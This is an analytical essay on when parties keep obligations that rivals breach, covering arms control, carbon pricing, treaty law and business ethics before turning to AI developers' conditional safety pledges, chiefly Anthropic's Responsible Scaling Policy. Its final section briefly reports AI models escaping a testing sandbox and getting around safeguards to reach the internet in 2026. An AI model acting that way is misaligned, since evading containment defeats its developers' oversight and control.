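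### Germ weapons and nuclear tests

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons and confined American research to defence. His advisers thought that these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and might help weaker states threaten the United States. The Soviet Union had insisted on a single treaty covering both biological and chemical weapons, but in 1971 it agreed to a separate one on biological weapons. States began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975.

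Many states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union, one of its three depositary governments, secretly expanded its germ weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed these weapons and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

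The convention had no inspections, so the Soviet Union could appear to follow the American example without giving up its weapons. Some Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had really stopped. The United States had destroyed its stocks and opened former weapons laboratories to other research, but an outsider could not easily rule out a hidden programme. Nixon gave up enough to persuade many governments, but not the one whose restraint mattered most. His decision may still have been right, since his government thought the United States was better off without the weapons whatever others did.

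In August 1985, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. He extended the moratorium several times. The Reagan administration refused to join, arguing that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and that the United States needed to test to maintain and modernise its arsenal. The United States carried out more than twenty tests during the moratorium, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

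Gorbachev's moratorium still had some effects and persuaded some Americans, though not the administration that controlled US tests. In 1986 the Soviet authorities let American scientists set up seismic instruments near their main test site, which showed that monitoring inside the country was feasible. That August, the US House of Representatives voted to stop funding all but the smallest tests, but the measure did not become law.

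### The reductions of 1991

On 27 September 1991, without waiting for a treaty, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical nuclear weapons from its ships and take its strategic bombers off alert. Eight days later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures, and Boris Yeltsin extended them in January 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The two sides withdrew thousands of warheads from service much faster than they could have through negotiation.

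This is probably the clearest case of one nuclear power following another, but both governments had strong reasons to act anyway. A failed coup in Moscow that August had raised fears that the Soviet leadership would lose control of warheads scattered across its republics. The weapons had also lost most of their purpose as the confrontation in Europe ended. Bush's announcement made cuts easier for Gorbachev to defend politically and gave him some assurance that he would not be disarming alone. Neither side's cuts were formally verified, and American officials later complained that Russia had not fully kept its promises.

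### How carbon pricing spreads

There are only a handful of cases in arms control, but dozens of governments have introduced carbon prices. *The International Diffusion of Policies for Climate Change Mitigation* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) uses adoptions of carbon taxes and emissions trading schemes between 1988 and 2020 to estimate how a country's chance of adopting one in a given year depended on earlier adoption elsewhere. It gives more weight to adoption by countries that were close by or had large economies, and controls for differences in income, growth, emissions and trade, and for separate trends on each continent.

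One study found that countries were more likely to adopt a carbon price if nearby countries or major trading partners already had one. Its main estimate is that adoption in Canada raises the probability of later adoption in the United States by about 11 per cent. The study also simulated each country in turn being the first to adopt, in 1988. For about 85 per cent of countries, imitation abroad avoided more emissions by 2019 than the country's own price did at home. Most countries emit little, so even a slightly greater chance that a large neighbour acts can reduce expected emissions by more than they could cut themselves.

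If that is right, a small state's share of world emissions is not enough to show that its own restraint is futile. But the simulation assumes that a carbon price cuts emissions by the same percentage everywhere, and some governments set the price so low that it changes little. Neighbours may also adopt the same policy because they face the same pressures. The researchers ran a placebo test that assigned distances between countries at random and found no sign of a spurious effect, but this test cannot rule out every shared cause.

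An earlier study by Geoffroy Dolphin and Michael Pollitt found no evidence that either carbon taxes or trading schemes spread in this way. Linsenmeier and colleagues suggest that their result differs because they treat the two as versions of one policy. When they analyse taxes and trading schemes separately, the effects are similar in size but no longer statistically significant. They also expect imitation to add only about 11 percentage points to the share of the world's countries that adopt a carbon price by 2050. Future data will be harder to interpret, because the European Union now charges for the carbon in some imports and reduces the charge if the exporter has already paid a carbon price at home. A government may therefore adopt a carbon price because of this charge rather than because other countries have one.

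### After the United States left the Paris Agreement

One party's defection may also lead others to defect. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, for the second time. Indonesia's climate envoy asked why his country should comply if the United States would not, and Argentina's government considered leaving. But when the American withdrawal took effect a year later, no other state had followed.

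This shows less solidarity than it seems to, because states choose their own targets under the agreement and membership requires little of them. Most missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting new targets, though Trump's order came too shortly before it to explain much of the delay. In September 2025 China promised for the first time to cut its total emissions, but many analysts thought its target of 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035 was too low. The other large emitters stayed in the treaty but did not make up for the American shortfall.

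### Why some examples fail

Gorbachev's two moratoriums on nuclear testing come close to a controlled comparison because the Soviet offer was much the same both times. The United States did not follow the first, in 1985. After he stopped testing again in October 1991, the US Congress imposed its own moratorium within a year, and the United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since September 1992. The main difference was that the United States had less desire to continue testing, since the Cold War had ended and American leaders saw less need for new warheads.

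An example seems to work best on parties held back by doubt, and much less well on those that simply prefer to go on as they are. Bush and Gorbachev both wanted to remove short-range warheads in 1991, but each needed some assurance about the other. Soviet leaders in the 1970s still wanted germ weapons and could keep them in secret. Visibility helps because it lets a sincere follower prove its restraint and exposes a false one, but the tests of 1985 to 1987 show that it is not enough.

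A party deciding whether to go first should ask why the others are holding back. If they say they are afraid of acting alone, a visible, time-limited step can test whether they mean it. If they have refused under every condition offered, the same step will probably achieve little. Going first probably looks more effective in the historical record than it is, because leaders tend to do it when they already expect others to follow.

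### From students to governments

Laboratory games isolate the effect of an example better than historical cases do, because chance decides who leads. But the players are mostly students who risk small sums, meet anonymously and see exactly what everyone contributes. In *CO2 Emission Reduction*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues used real emission rights as the public good and groups of up to 60 people. Participants took account of what the others did only in the first rounds. This may be because the climate depends on billions of people outside the room, so what 59 others do barely affects whether a contribution is worthwhile.

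Some differences between governments and the students in experiments make governments more likely to follow an example. There are fewer than 200 governments, they deal with one another for decades, and they can explain what a step means and what they want in return. They can also reward those who follow their example or penalise those who don't. Other differences make following less likely. States can hide what they do, and they vary so much in size and wealth that it is often unclear what would count as matching another's contribution. A minister who wants to reciprocate may still have to persuade a cabinet, a legislature and the industries that would pay. The proportion of students who cooperate conditionally is therefore not an estimate of the proportion of states that will.

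Firms are even harder to compare with students, because a rival can profit from their restraint by taking their customers. Other firms are more likely to follow an example that costs little to copy than one that means giving up a profitable product. Several AI companies, for instance, published safety policies after a competitor had done so. If a workshop installs a cheap and effective settling tank, other owners may copy it even if they don't care about the river. If the tank is expensive, its owner can still show the authorities that the technology works, which makes it easier for them to require every workshop to install one.

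## Which obligations survive another party's breach

When others refuse to follow a party's example, or promise to and then cheat, which of its duties remain depends largely on whom it owes them to. Suppose two states at war have agreed not to fish in a strait and to feed each other's prisoners. If one sends boats into the strait, the other may do so too, because it gave up fishing there in exchange for the same restraint. But if one starves its prisoners, the other must still feed those it holds, because it owes the food to the prisoners, who had no part in the breach.

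The five views disagree most about this difference. Reciprocity explains the fishing agreement well but the case of the prisoners badly. If each party must instead act as everyone should, the case of the prisoners is easy to explain, but it is hard to see why the fishing agreement should ever lapse.

As a rough test, an obligation survives another party's breach if the other parties could not have released you from it by consent. Two governments can cancel a fishing agreement whenever both want to, so it is unsurprising that a breach by one lets the other withdraw. But they cannot cancel what they owe to prisoners of war, because the 1949 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war forbids special agreements that worsen prisoners' treatment and does not let prisoners give up their own rights under it.

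### Article 60

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which states adopted in 1969, covers the consequences of breaching a treaty, but it applies only to a *material* breach (FCDO, 1980). A state commits one if it repudiates the treaty without a lawful ground or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. Read literally, this definition concerns the importance of the provision rather than the size of the violation. Under a fishing treaty, a state that exceeds its catch limit by one boat's catch may therefore commit a material breach, while one that files all its catch reports a month late probably does not.

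If a treaty has only two parties, a material breach by one entitles the other to suspend or end it. In February 2019 the United States suspended a 1987 treaty with Moscow on medium-range missiles, accusing Russia of deploying a type the treaty banned. Russia denied this and suspended the treaty too, and six months later the United States withdrew.

With more than two parties, the options depend on who is responding:

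- All the other parties, if they are unanimous, may suspend or end the treaty, either towards the defaulter alone or for everyone.
- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the defaulter.
- Any party except the defaulter may suspend the treaty for itself, but only if a material breach of such a treaty radically changes every party's position with respect to further performance.

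Suppose one of the five fishing states breaks a treaty on catch limits. A specially affected state gains little from its right to suspend the treaty towards the defaulter, because catching more fish would also hurt the states that comply. Whether it may suspend the treaty altogether depends on the payoffs. In the basic fishery, the four complying states still gain 1 unit each, so it would be hard to call the change in their position radical. If recovery needs all five states, a single breach turns each complying state's gain of 2 into a loss of 3, and each has a good case for suspending at once. Disarmament is the usual example, because a single holdout endangers the rest.

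A state with good grounds to stop performing must first notify the other parties, say what it proposes to do and why, and normally wait at least three months. If another party objects, the parties must seek a peaceful settlement. During a suspension, they must not obstruct the treaty's resumption. A state also cannot justify stopping by claiming that performance has become impossible or that circumstances have changed, if its own breach caused the impossibility or the change.

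The fifth paragraph of Article 60, which Switzerland proposed at the Vienna conference, exempts one group of duties from all these rules. A breach does not justify suspending or ending provisions that protect the human person in treaties of a humanitarian character, especially bans on reprisals against the people those treaties protect. This exception gives legal form to the moral idea in the prisoners' case, but it is narrower than that idea. It does not cover a catch limit just because coastal villagers live on the fish. If the parties let such a treaty collapse, the villagers have to rely on other law or on a moral claim that no court will enforce.

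### Countermeasures

An injured state can also leave the treaty in force and temporarily withhold something it owes the wrongdoer. Lawyers call this a countermeasure. The International Law Commission (2001), the United Nations body that drafts and codifies international law, limits countermeasures in Articles 49 to 54 of its articles on state responsibility.

An injured state may use a countermeasure only to get the wrongdoer to stop and repair the damage, not to punish it, and must end the measure once the wrongdoer complies. As far as possible, it should choose a measure that lets it resume performance later. Before acting, it must demand compliance and offer to negotiate. It may act only against the wrongdoer, so if the measure also breaches an obligation to a third state, the injured state still wrongs that third state. A company that merely loses business because two governments have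 suspended a trade agreement has no such complaint.

A state that takes countermeasures may have to answer for its own wrongful conduct if it was mistaken about the breach. This rule is stricter than Hobbes's, which let a reasonable suspicion void a covenant. It suits governments because they can usually investigate before they act, and because they benefit from suspecting one another.

Article 51 of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) requires a countermeasure to be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. In 1978 French police stopped passengers from leaving a Pan Am aircraft in Paris because the airline had moved them to a smaller plane in London. The United States responded with an order barring some Air France flights to Los Angeles, and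 an arbitral tribunal found the response acceptable. In 1992, after Hungary had abandoned the two countries' joint dam project, Czechoslovakia diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own territory. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that the diversion was disproportionate, and that the treaty behind the project still bound both sides although both had broken it.

The injured state may respond by suspending a different obligation from the one breached. The International Law Commission points out that limiting the response to the same obligation would favour states that commit outrages their victims would not and should not copy. A fishing state can therefore close its ports to boats from a state that breaches a fishing agreement, even if a treaty had opened the ports to them.

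A state must honor certain obligations whatever the other side has done. Under Article 50, a countermeasure may not involve the threat or use of force, infringe fundamental human rights, or breach humanitarian bans on reprisals. It also may not violate a peremptory norm, which is a rule that no state may set aside, such as the ban on genocide. Diplomats also keep their immunity, partly because states in a dispute need to communicate.

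The Commission left open whether a state that suffered no injury may take countermeasures on behalf of others. It called such cases controversial and the practice embryonic. This gap matters most to people mistreated by their own government.

### Reprisals in war

In wartime, a reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act against an enemy that has broken the laws of war. The customary limits resemble those on countermeasures. A reprisal must respond to a serious violation and aim to stop it. It must also be proportionate, a last resort, and ordered by a senior authority. But reprisals can kill, and the people killed usually had no part in the violation.

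Treaties have banned reprisals against more and more groups of people. A 1929 convention banned them against prisoners of war. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 added the wounded and civilians in enemy hands, and a 1977 protocol extended the ban to attacks on civilians generally. The United States never ratified the protocol, however, and Britain reserved a right to respond with reprisals to serious and deliberate attacks on its own civilians.

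The ban on poison gas was for a long time conditional. Many states that joined the Geneva Protocol of 1925 declared that it would not bind them towards an enemy that used gas first. These reservations treated soldiers as instruments of their state, which could forfeit their protection. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 removed this condition among its members, who promised never to use chemical weapons "under any circumstances". A conditional duty can thus become unconditional when states change their minds about whom it protects.

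The record of reprisals is not encouraging, though supporters argue that banning them leaves victims without a remedy, since an army that need not fear retaliation has less reason to behave. In October 1942, for example, Germany shackled more than a thousand Allied prisoners, complaining that British raiders had tied up German captives. Britain and Canada shackled German prisoners in return. They stopped in December, but Germany kept men in chains for most of another year. The British and Canadian reprisal did not get the Allied prisoners unshackled, and it punished German prisoners who had not tied anyone up.

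### Leaving with notice

A state that withdraws from a treaty according to its terms does not breach it. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, the Vienna Convention allows withdrawal only where the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then requires at least twelve months' notice. Withdrawal ends future obligations but not those that have already fallen due, so a state that overfishes in May and leaves a fishing treaty in June is still responsible for the overfishing.

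Notice gives the other parties time to adjust, for example by drawing up a new treaty among themselves. Unless its text says otherwise, a treaty does not end merely because its membership falls below the number it needed to take effect, so the remaining parties may still be bound. If a fishing treaty needed all five ratifications to take effect and one state later leaves, the other four must keep limiting their catch or give notice too.

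Lawful withdrawal ends only the obligations a party owes the others under the agreement. When the United States left the Paris Agreement on a year's notice, it broke no promise to the other parties. But people in low-lying countries could still complain that its emissions harm them, because that complaint never depended on the agreement.

### Promises made alone

In the 1960s and early 1970s, France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. Australia and New Zealand sued in 1973, but France refused to appear in court. In June 1974 the French embassy told New Zealand that the coming series of tests would be the last of its kind "in the normal course of events". In July the president said it would be the last, without that qualification, and in October the defence minister said twice that there would be no atmospheric tests in 1975.

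The International Court of Justice (1974) held, by nine votes to six, that New Zealand's claim no longer had any object, because France's public statements legally bound it to stop its atmospheric nuclear tests. A public declaration creates an obligation if the state making it intends to be bound, even if no other state gives anything in exchange, accepts the declaration or replies to it. The Court based this rule on good faith, which it also treated as the basis of the rule that states must keep their treaties. France had to assume that other states might rely on what it said, so it was not free to reconsider arbitrarily.

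New Zealand had not relied on the statements. Its prime minister said in November that France had left the option of further tests open. The obligation therefore came from what France had invited others to believe, whether or not they believed it. Critics can fairly object that France never said it was accepting a legal duty and had always denied that any rule prohibited its tests. Governments would also announce fewer plans if courts readily treated plans as promises, and this would hamper gradual steps of the kind Osgood proposed.

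The Court limited that danger by interpreting such declarations restrictively. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand asked the Court to reopen the case. The Court refused because its 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

A lone pledge can still be revoked, however. The International Law Commission's (2006) guidelines forbid only *arbitrary* revocation. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms the declaration set for its own withdrawal, how far those to whom the state owes the obligation have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. Kennedy's 1963 promise to stop atmospheric tests was conditional, so its own terms allowed for release. A government that simply promises to keep its boats in port for three years has a weaker case for revoking that promise when nobody follows, because it knew that others might refuse and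 can hardly call their refusal a change of circumstances.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives a further reason why reliance matters morally. He argues that someone who leads others to expect him to do something, and knows they will lose out if he doesn't, must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Warning them in time or compensating them may be enough, but sometimes he must do what they expected. If a port has converted its fish-processing plant because of the three-year pledge, the government may owe it the cost of converting back. A neighbouring state that merely enjoyed the extra cod has lost a windfall and can ask for much less. An AI company that publishes a promise to pause and later withdraws it faces similar questions, although the Court's rule applies only to states.

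### "Everyone's doing it"

People in business seldom have a treaty to consult when their competitors misbehave. Ronald Green (1991), in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, asks when a manager may join in a common but undesirable practice. He is looking for a justification, which means that the act deserves no blame, and not just an excuse for doing something impermissible. In outline, his five conditions concern the following points:

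1. Refusing would unavoidably do serious harm to you or to people for whom you are responsible.
2. Joining in would not itself do others harm out of proportion to the harm you avoid.
3. Joining in would not encourage others to behave in the same way or worse.
4. Refusing would not discourage anyone from the practice.
5. Refusing would unavoidably cause other people greater harm than joining in.

Harm counts as unavoidable only after a fair look at the alternatives. Green judges the third and fourth points as if the conduct were a public rule, so an act gains no advantage from being secret. He uses this to answer a case from Bernard Williams in which a murderer offers to spare twenty people if you kill one. Although the fifth condition seems to favour killing, openly accepting such offers would encourage anyone who wanted to use others as agents of violence.

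The fifth condition is easy to abuse. Green recalls that members of the Jewish councils in German-occupied Europe often defended their cooperation as a way to prevent something worse. He considers the reasoning valid but says the factual claim usually proved tragically wrong.

Richard De George (1991), in *Green and Everybody's Doing It*, replies that people do not usually accept "everybody's doing it" as a justification for an otherwise immoral act. He recalls that Abraham asked God to spare Sodom if it held ten just men, and did not plead that everyone there behaved alike. De George's reply fits lying and theft better than it fits practices whose wrongness depends partly on how many people observe a rule against them.

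Suppose a builder is bidding for a hospital contract, and its three rivals all bribe the health ministry. Losing one contract is seldom serious harm, so the first condition probably fails. If the builder also pays a bribe and recovers the money by using cheaper concrete, it harms patients and taxpayers, and each bribe strengthens officials' belief that firms will pay. Green notes that refusing such payments may also prevent later demands. The answer is different if an official demands a small payment before letting a sick employee leave the country, because the builder is then closer to a victim of extortion than to a competitor in a corrupt market.

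The American experience also casts doubt on the claim that refusing to bribe discourages nobody. In 1977 the United States prohibited its companies from bribing foreign officials, while some other rich countries let firms deduct such bribes from their taxes. American companies complained that they were losing contracts, which helped persuade their government to seek a common rule. In 1997 the main industrial countries signed a convention against foreign bribery. Twenty years is a long time for a firm to wait, but the episode shows that companies that lose business under a rule can become effective advocates for extending it to others.

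Suppose a dye works and its rivals all legally discharge untreated waste. Treating the waste would cost 8 per cent of sales. If the works earns a margin of 5 per cent, it would have to close, and its customers would go to firms that pollute just as much. The first condition holds, and refusing to pollute would discourage nobody. If those firms pollute more, people downstream would be worse off, which satisfies the fifth condition. With a margin of 12 per cent, the works could pay for treatment and stay open, so it could not claim that it had no choice.

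Whether the second condition is met depends on what the waste does. The dye works may be justified in carrying on while it presses for a stricter law if the waste discolours the river, but not if the waste poisons wells, because saving a business does not justify killing people. Green quotes the philosopher Kurt Baier, who thought that a person must refrain from a practice that the group's morality, custom or law already forbids, regardless of the immediate consequences. This counts against the bribe more clearly than against the discharge. But a legal limit shows only what a legislature has agreed to prohibit, sometimes after polluters have lobbied it.

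### Competition as a partial excuse

The philosopher Joseph Heath compares the market to a sport. Its rules let competitors hurt one another because competition benefits people in general, so a firm may take a rival's customers even if the rival then closes. But *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World* (Steinberg, 2017) explains that, for Heath, managers should avoid ways of making a profit that would not be available under perfect competition. These include dumping waste on people who receive nothing in return, even where it is legal.

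On this account, competition partly excuses a firm that keeps polluting. The firm does wrong, but it might lose its market to other polluters if it stopped, so it deserves less blame than a polluting monopolist that could easily afford to stop.

Steinberg objects that Heath's approach does not apply in a non-ideal world. Economics gives this objection some support. Economists have known since the 1950s that when a market fails to meet one condition for efficiency, meeting the others may not bring it any closer to efficiency. Endörfer and Larue argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that under such conditions the approach asks too much of firms if they must achieve efficiency, and too little if they may give up that goal. They add that it would permit significant harms even in a perfect market.

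The excuse is stronger against rival dye works than against the people who drink from the river, who never took part in the competition. The rivals chose to compete and can hardly complain when a competitor adopts their own methods.

### From duties that lapse to duties that do not

The order below runs from the duties that lapse most readily to those that do not lapse at all.

| Duty | Whom the party owes it to | What another party's breach changes |
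|---|---|---|
| A concession traded with one partner, such as landing rights | That partner | A material breach lets the party suspend or end it |
| A contribution that is useless or dangerous unless everyone contributes | All the other parties | One serious breach can be enough, after notice |
| A contribution to a scheme that still works despite some cheats | Those who still comply | The duty continues while enough others comply, as fair play requires |
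| A pledge made alone | Those whom it invited to rely on it | Very little, unless the pledge was conditional; the party may still withdraw it with care for those who relied on it |
| Not harming outsiders | The outsiders | The cost of compliance may reduce blame, but the claim remains |
| Not killing, torturing or starving people in one's power | Those people | Nothing |

Positions in the middle of the table can change with the facts. If so many members cheat that a scheme collapses, contributions once owed to loyal members may become futile. A pledge is easier to withdraw if nobody has relied on it than if a town has spent its savings because of it.

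Several of these duties can also apply to the same act. Suppose a state has signed a treaty against dumping mercury in a river that supplies a city abroad. If the other signatories start dumping, they may lose their right to complain when that state does too, but the city's inhabitants keep their right to complain.

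## AI developers and states that restrain themselves while rivals do not

Companies that build advanced AI often say they would be more careful if their competitors were. Several of their leaders believe AI could help people make biological weapons, or that people could lose control of it. But testing and securing a model take time, and a company that does both may lose customers and researchers to one that does not. Governments say much the same about rival states. In both cases, a catastrophe would also harm people who took no part in the race, just as the workshops' waste harms the village downstream.

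Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, was the first to publish a policy on such risks. In less than three years, it went from a pledge that hardly depended on its rivals to promises that mostly depend on what they do.

### The pledge of 2023 and its exceptions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the policy set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic was to pause development and release.

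The one exception covered an "extreme emergency". Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions if, for example, a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe soon unless stopped, and AI would help stop it. A competitor that only tested its models less thoroughly would not have triggered the exception. It was about as narrow as the one Hobbes made, which released people from keeping their promises when no one else did because doing so would ruin them.

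The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception, which no longer required the other developer to be malicious or a catastrophe to be near. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate the danger, much as Johnson's herder may keep his cows but must campaign for an agreement. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were conditional in principle. However, the exception was in a footnote, and many people took the pledge to be binding.

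### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers could no longer do safety research or benefit the public.

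On this reasoning, a pause would prevent little harm, because others would build similar systems anyway, and would make matters worse, because those others are less careful, as in the case of the chemist George and his eager replacement. Both claims are empirical, and Anthropic still writes in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

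Anthropic withdrew its pledge because it predicted that its rivals would refuse to restrain themselves. Hobbes would have asked what new fact made this suspicion reasonable, since Anthropic already knew in 2023 that it had competitors. But a company that no longer expects to keep a promise has a reason to say so early, while others can still adjust their plans.

The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic promises to maintain its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It also promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. The industry-wide recommendations include security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model.

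According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic has changed its starting point for future safeguards, though it has not lowered any already in place. It used to start from a high standard, which it could lower if competitors did not meet a similar one. Now it starts from a lower standard and raises it if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. The change matters most when nobody knows what competitors are doing, because the stricter safeguards applied by default under the old policy and do not under the new one.

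### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy lists three situations in which Anthropic makes promises that depend on competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
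|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close to one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | To reduce risk at least as much as they do, and to delay until it can |
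| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is a significant improvement, and Anthropic could copy it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the first situation, Anthropic promises to hold back alone, but only for as long as its lead lasts. If it is three months ahead and the safety work takes five, the promise expires with two months of work left. Anthropic still rules out taking risks merely to extend a lead.

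The second promise is a conditional commitment, and by keeping it Anthropic would meet Goodin's test of willingness. But it binds Anthropic only if there is strong evidence about every relevant competitor. With four competitors and an independent 80 per cent chance of obtaining such evidence about each, Anthropic would have it about all four only 41 per cent of the time. One careless developer would also release Anthropic from the promise. The third promise needs only one good example, but it commits Anthropic to much less.

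None of these promises covers the case Anthropic gives as its reason for the change, in which several companies are close together and some are careless. In that case, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. It calls the commitments limited and expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether one applies.

### When every company's share of the risk is small

Where none of the promises applies, Anthropic relies on disclosure. It may defend a decision to go ahead by presenting a marginal risk analysis, which argues that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it does so when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish what it knows about its competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of going ahead and what it did to warn the public and encourage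 regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

These rules are stricter than letting a company say that others are worse. But suppose five companies each sell a model that could help someone make a weapon. An attacker needs only one model, so if any one company withdrew its own, the attacker would use another. Each company can therefore truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero, although together they create the whole danger. Pinkert's two factory owners were in the same position. Pinkert would ask each company what it would do if the other four stopped, and a marginal risk analysis does not cover that question.

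The duty to report on advocacy helps somewhat, because a company that cites its competitors' conduct must show what it did to change that conduct. But the policy does not specify how much advocacy is enough.

### The case for dropping the pledge

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, does not believe that any leading AI company would stop for long because of a policy like this one. He thinks removing the pledge gives up little and makes clear to regulators that they can't leave safety to the companies. He denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see another company's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning.

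Karnofsky also expects that a company which paused alone today would look alarmist and would help its rivals raise money and recruit staff. He thinks a proposal that everyone slow down is more persuasive when it comes from a company near the front. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but he objects to promising it in advance because nobody can yet specify those circumstances well. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead.

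In a report summarized by Fudan University, Anthropic proposed a coordinated slowdown and said that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less. Anthropic does not need the stronger claim that a lone pause would help nobody. A lone pause could still slightly reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and that reduction may be worth a large commercial loss.

Another defence is that the pledge was badly designed. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have faced expensive requirements, or even a pause, as soon as it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, which gave it a reason not to make that declaration. Karnofsky adds that some of the strongest security measures are not currently achievable. Both points would still apply if every competitor had made the same pledge, though a pause would then have harmed Anthropic less.

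### What the pledge was worth

Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted others to address the collective problem. They do not expect the same reaction to a report in which the company says the risk is unacceptable but releases the model anyway. Experiments on leading by example support them to some extent, since an example tends to persuade more people when it involves a sacrifice. Karnofsky replies that governments and rivals would not have believed the signal. Nobody has tested this, because Anthropic never paused under the pledge.

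Some critics also say that Anthropic employees described the policy to them as binding, and that people chose careers with it in mind. Karnofsky says that he has seen few specific examples. Williams and Freund hold that Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and failed to correct it. If they are right, the footnote does not fully answer the complaint, because the expectations a party knowingly encourages matter under Scanlon's principle. A party can meet the resulting duty by warning people in time, but Anthropic announced the change on the day it took effect.

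Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks after 2023, many modelled on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund worry that some will now weaken their own commitments without adding the disclosures Anthropic introduced. If they did, Anthropic would have helped cause the carelessness it cites.

Anthropic also has a financial interest in concluding that it should not pause. It raised 81.3 billion dollars when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). This is a reason to have someone else check the premises of its argument, though it does not show that the argument is wrong. The company still largely reports on itself and has to commission an outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances.

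Williams and Freund, who write for themselves and not for GovAI, the research organisation that published their assessment, compare three options:

1. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and paused when necessary. It would have fallen behind and, as it sees things, lost its ability to do safety research.
2. It could have kept the pledge and invoked the exception. This would have tempted it to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.
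3. It could drop the pledge, explain why and introduce other measures.

Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would really pause, and they prefer the third option because they think it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. But the new policy leaves in place the temptation they see in the second option, since it also allows Anthropic to argue from marginal risk. Anthropic had other options too. It could have moved the exception out of the footnote and kept the strict safeguards as its starting point, so that it had to prove its competitors were careless before lowering them. Williams and Freund also suggest smaller promises that it could have made unconditionally, such as minimum spending on its safety goals.

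### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat rivals' conduct

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar exception. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

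OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's reasoning in one respect, because a prediction about competitors would not satisfy it. But a company that only has to be more careful than the least careful developer could have very weak safeguards if that developer had almost none. The condition about overall risk has to prevent this, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

Google DeepMind is less specific. The 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework says that some safeguards are worth much less to society unless all relevant developers adopt them, and that the company's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It sets no test for when too few have done so.

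### Restraint in 2026

AI companies held back several times in 2026 without waiting for their rivals to do the same. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources into safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models because one of them had got around its safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said this pause weakened its competitive position.

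These pauses count against the claim that no company will slow down while others carry on. But they look more like companies dealing with their own hazards than lone sacrifices for the common good. A company whose models break into other people's computers has legal and commercial reasons to pause, and pausing prevents harm by its own models whatever its rivals do.

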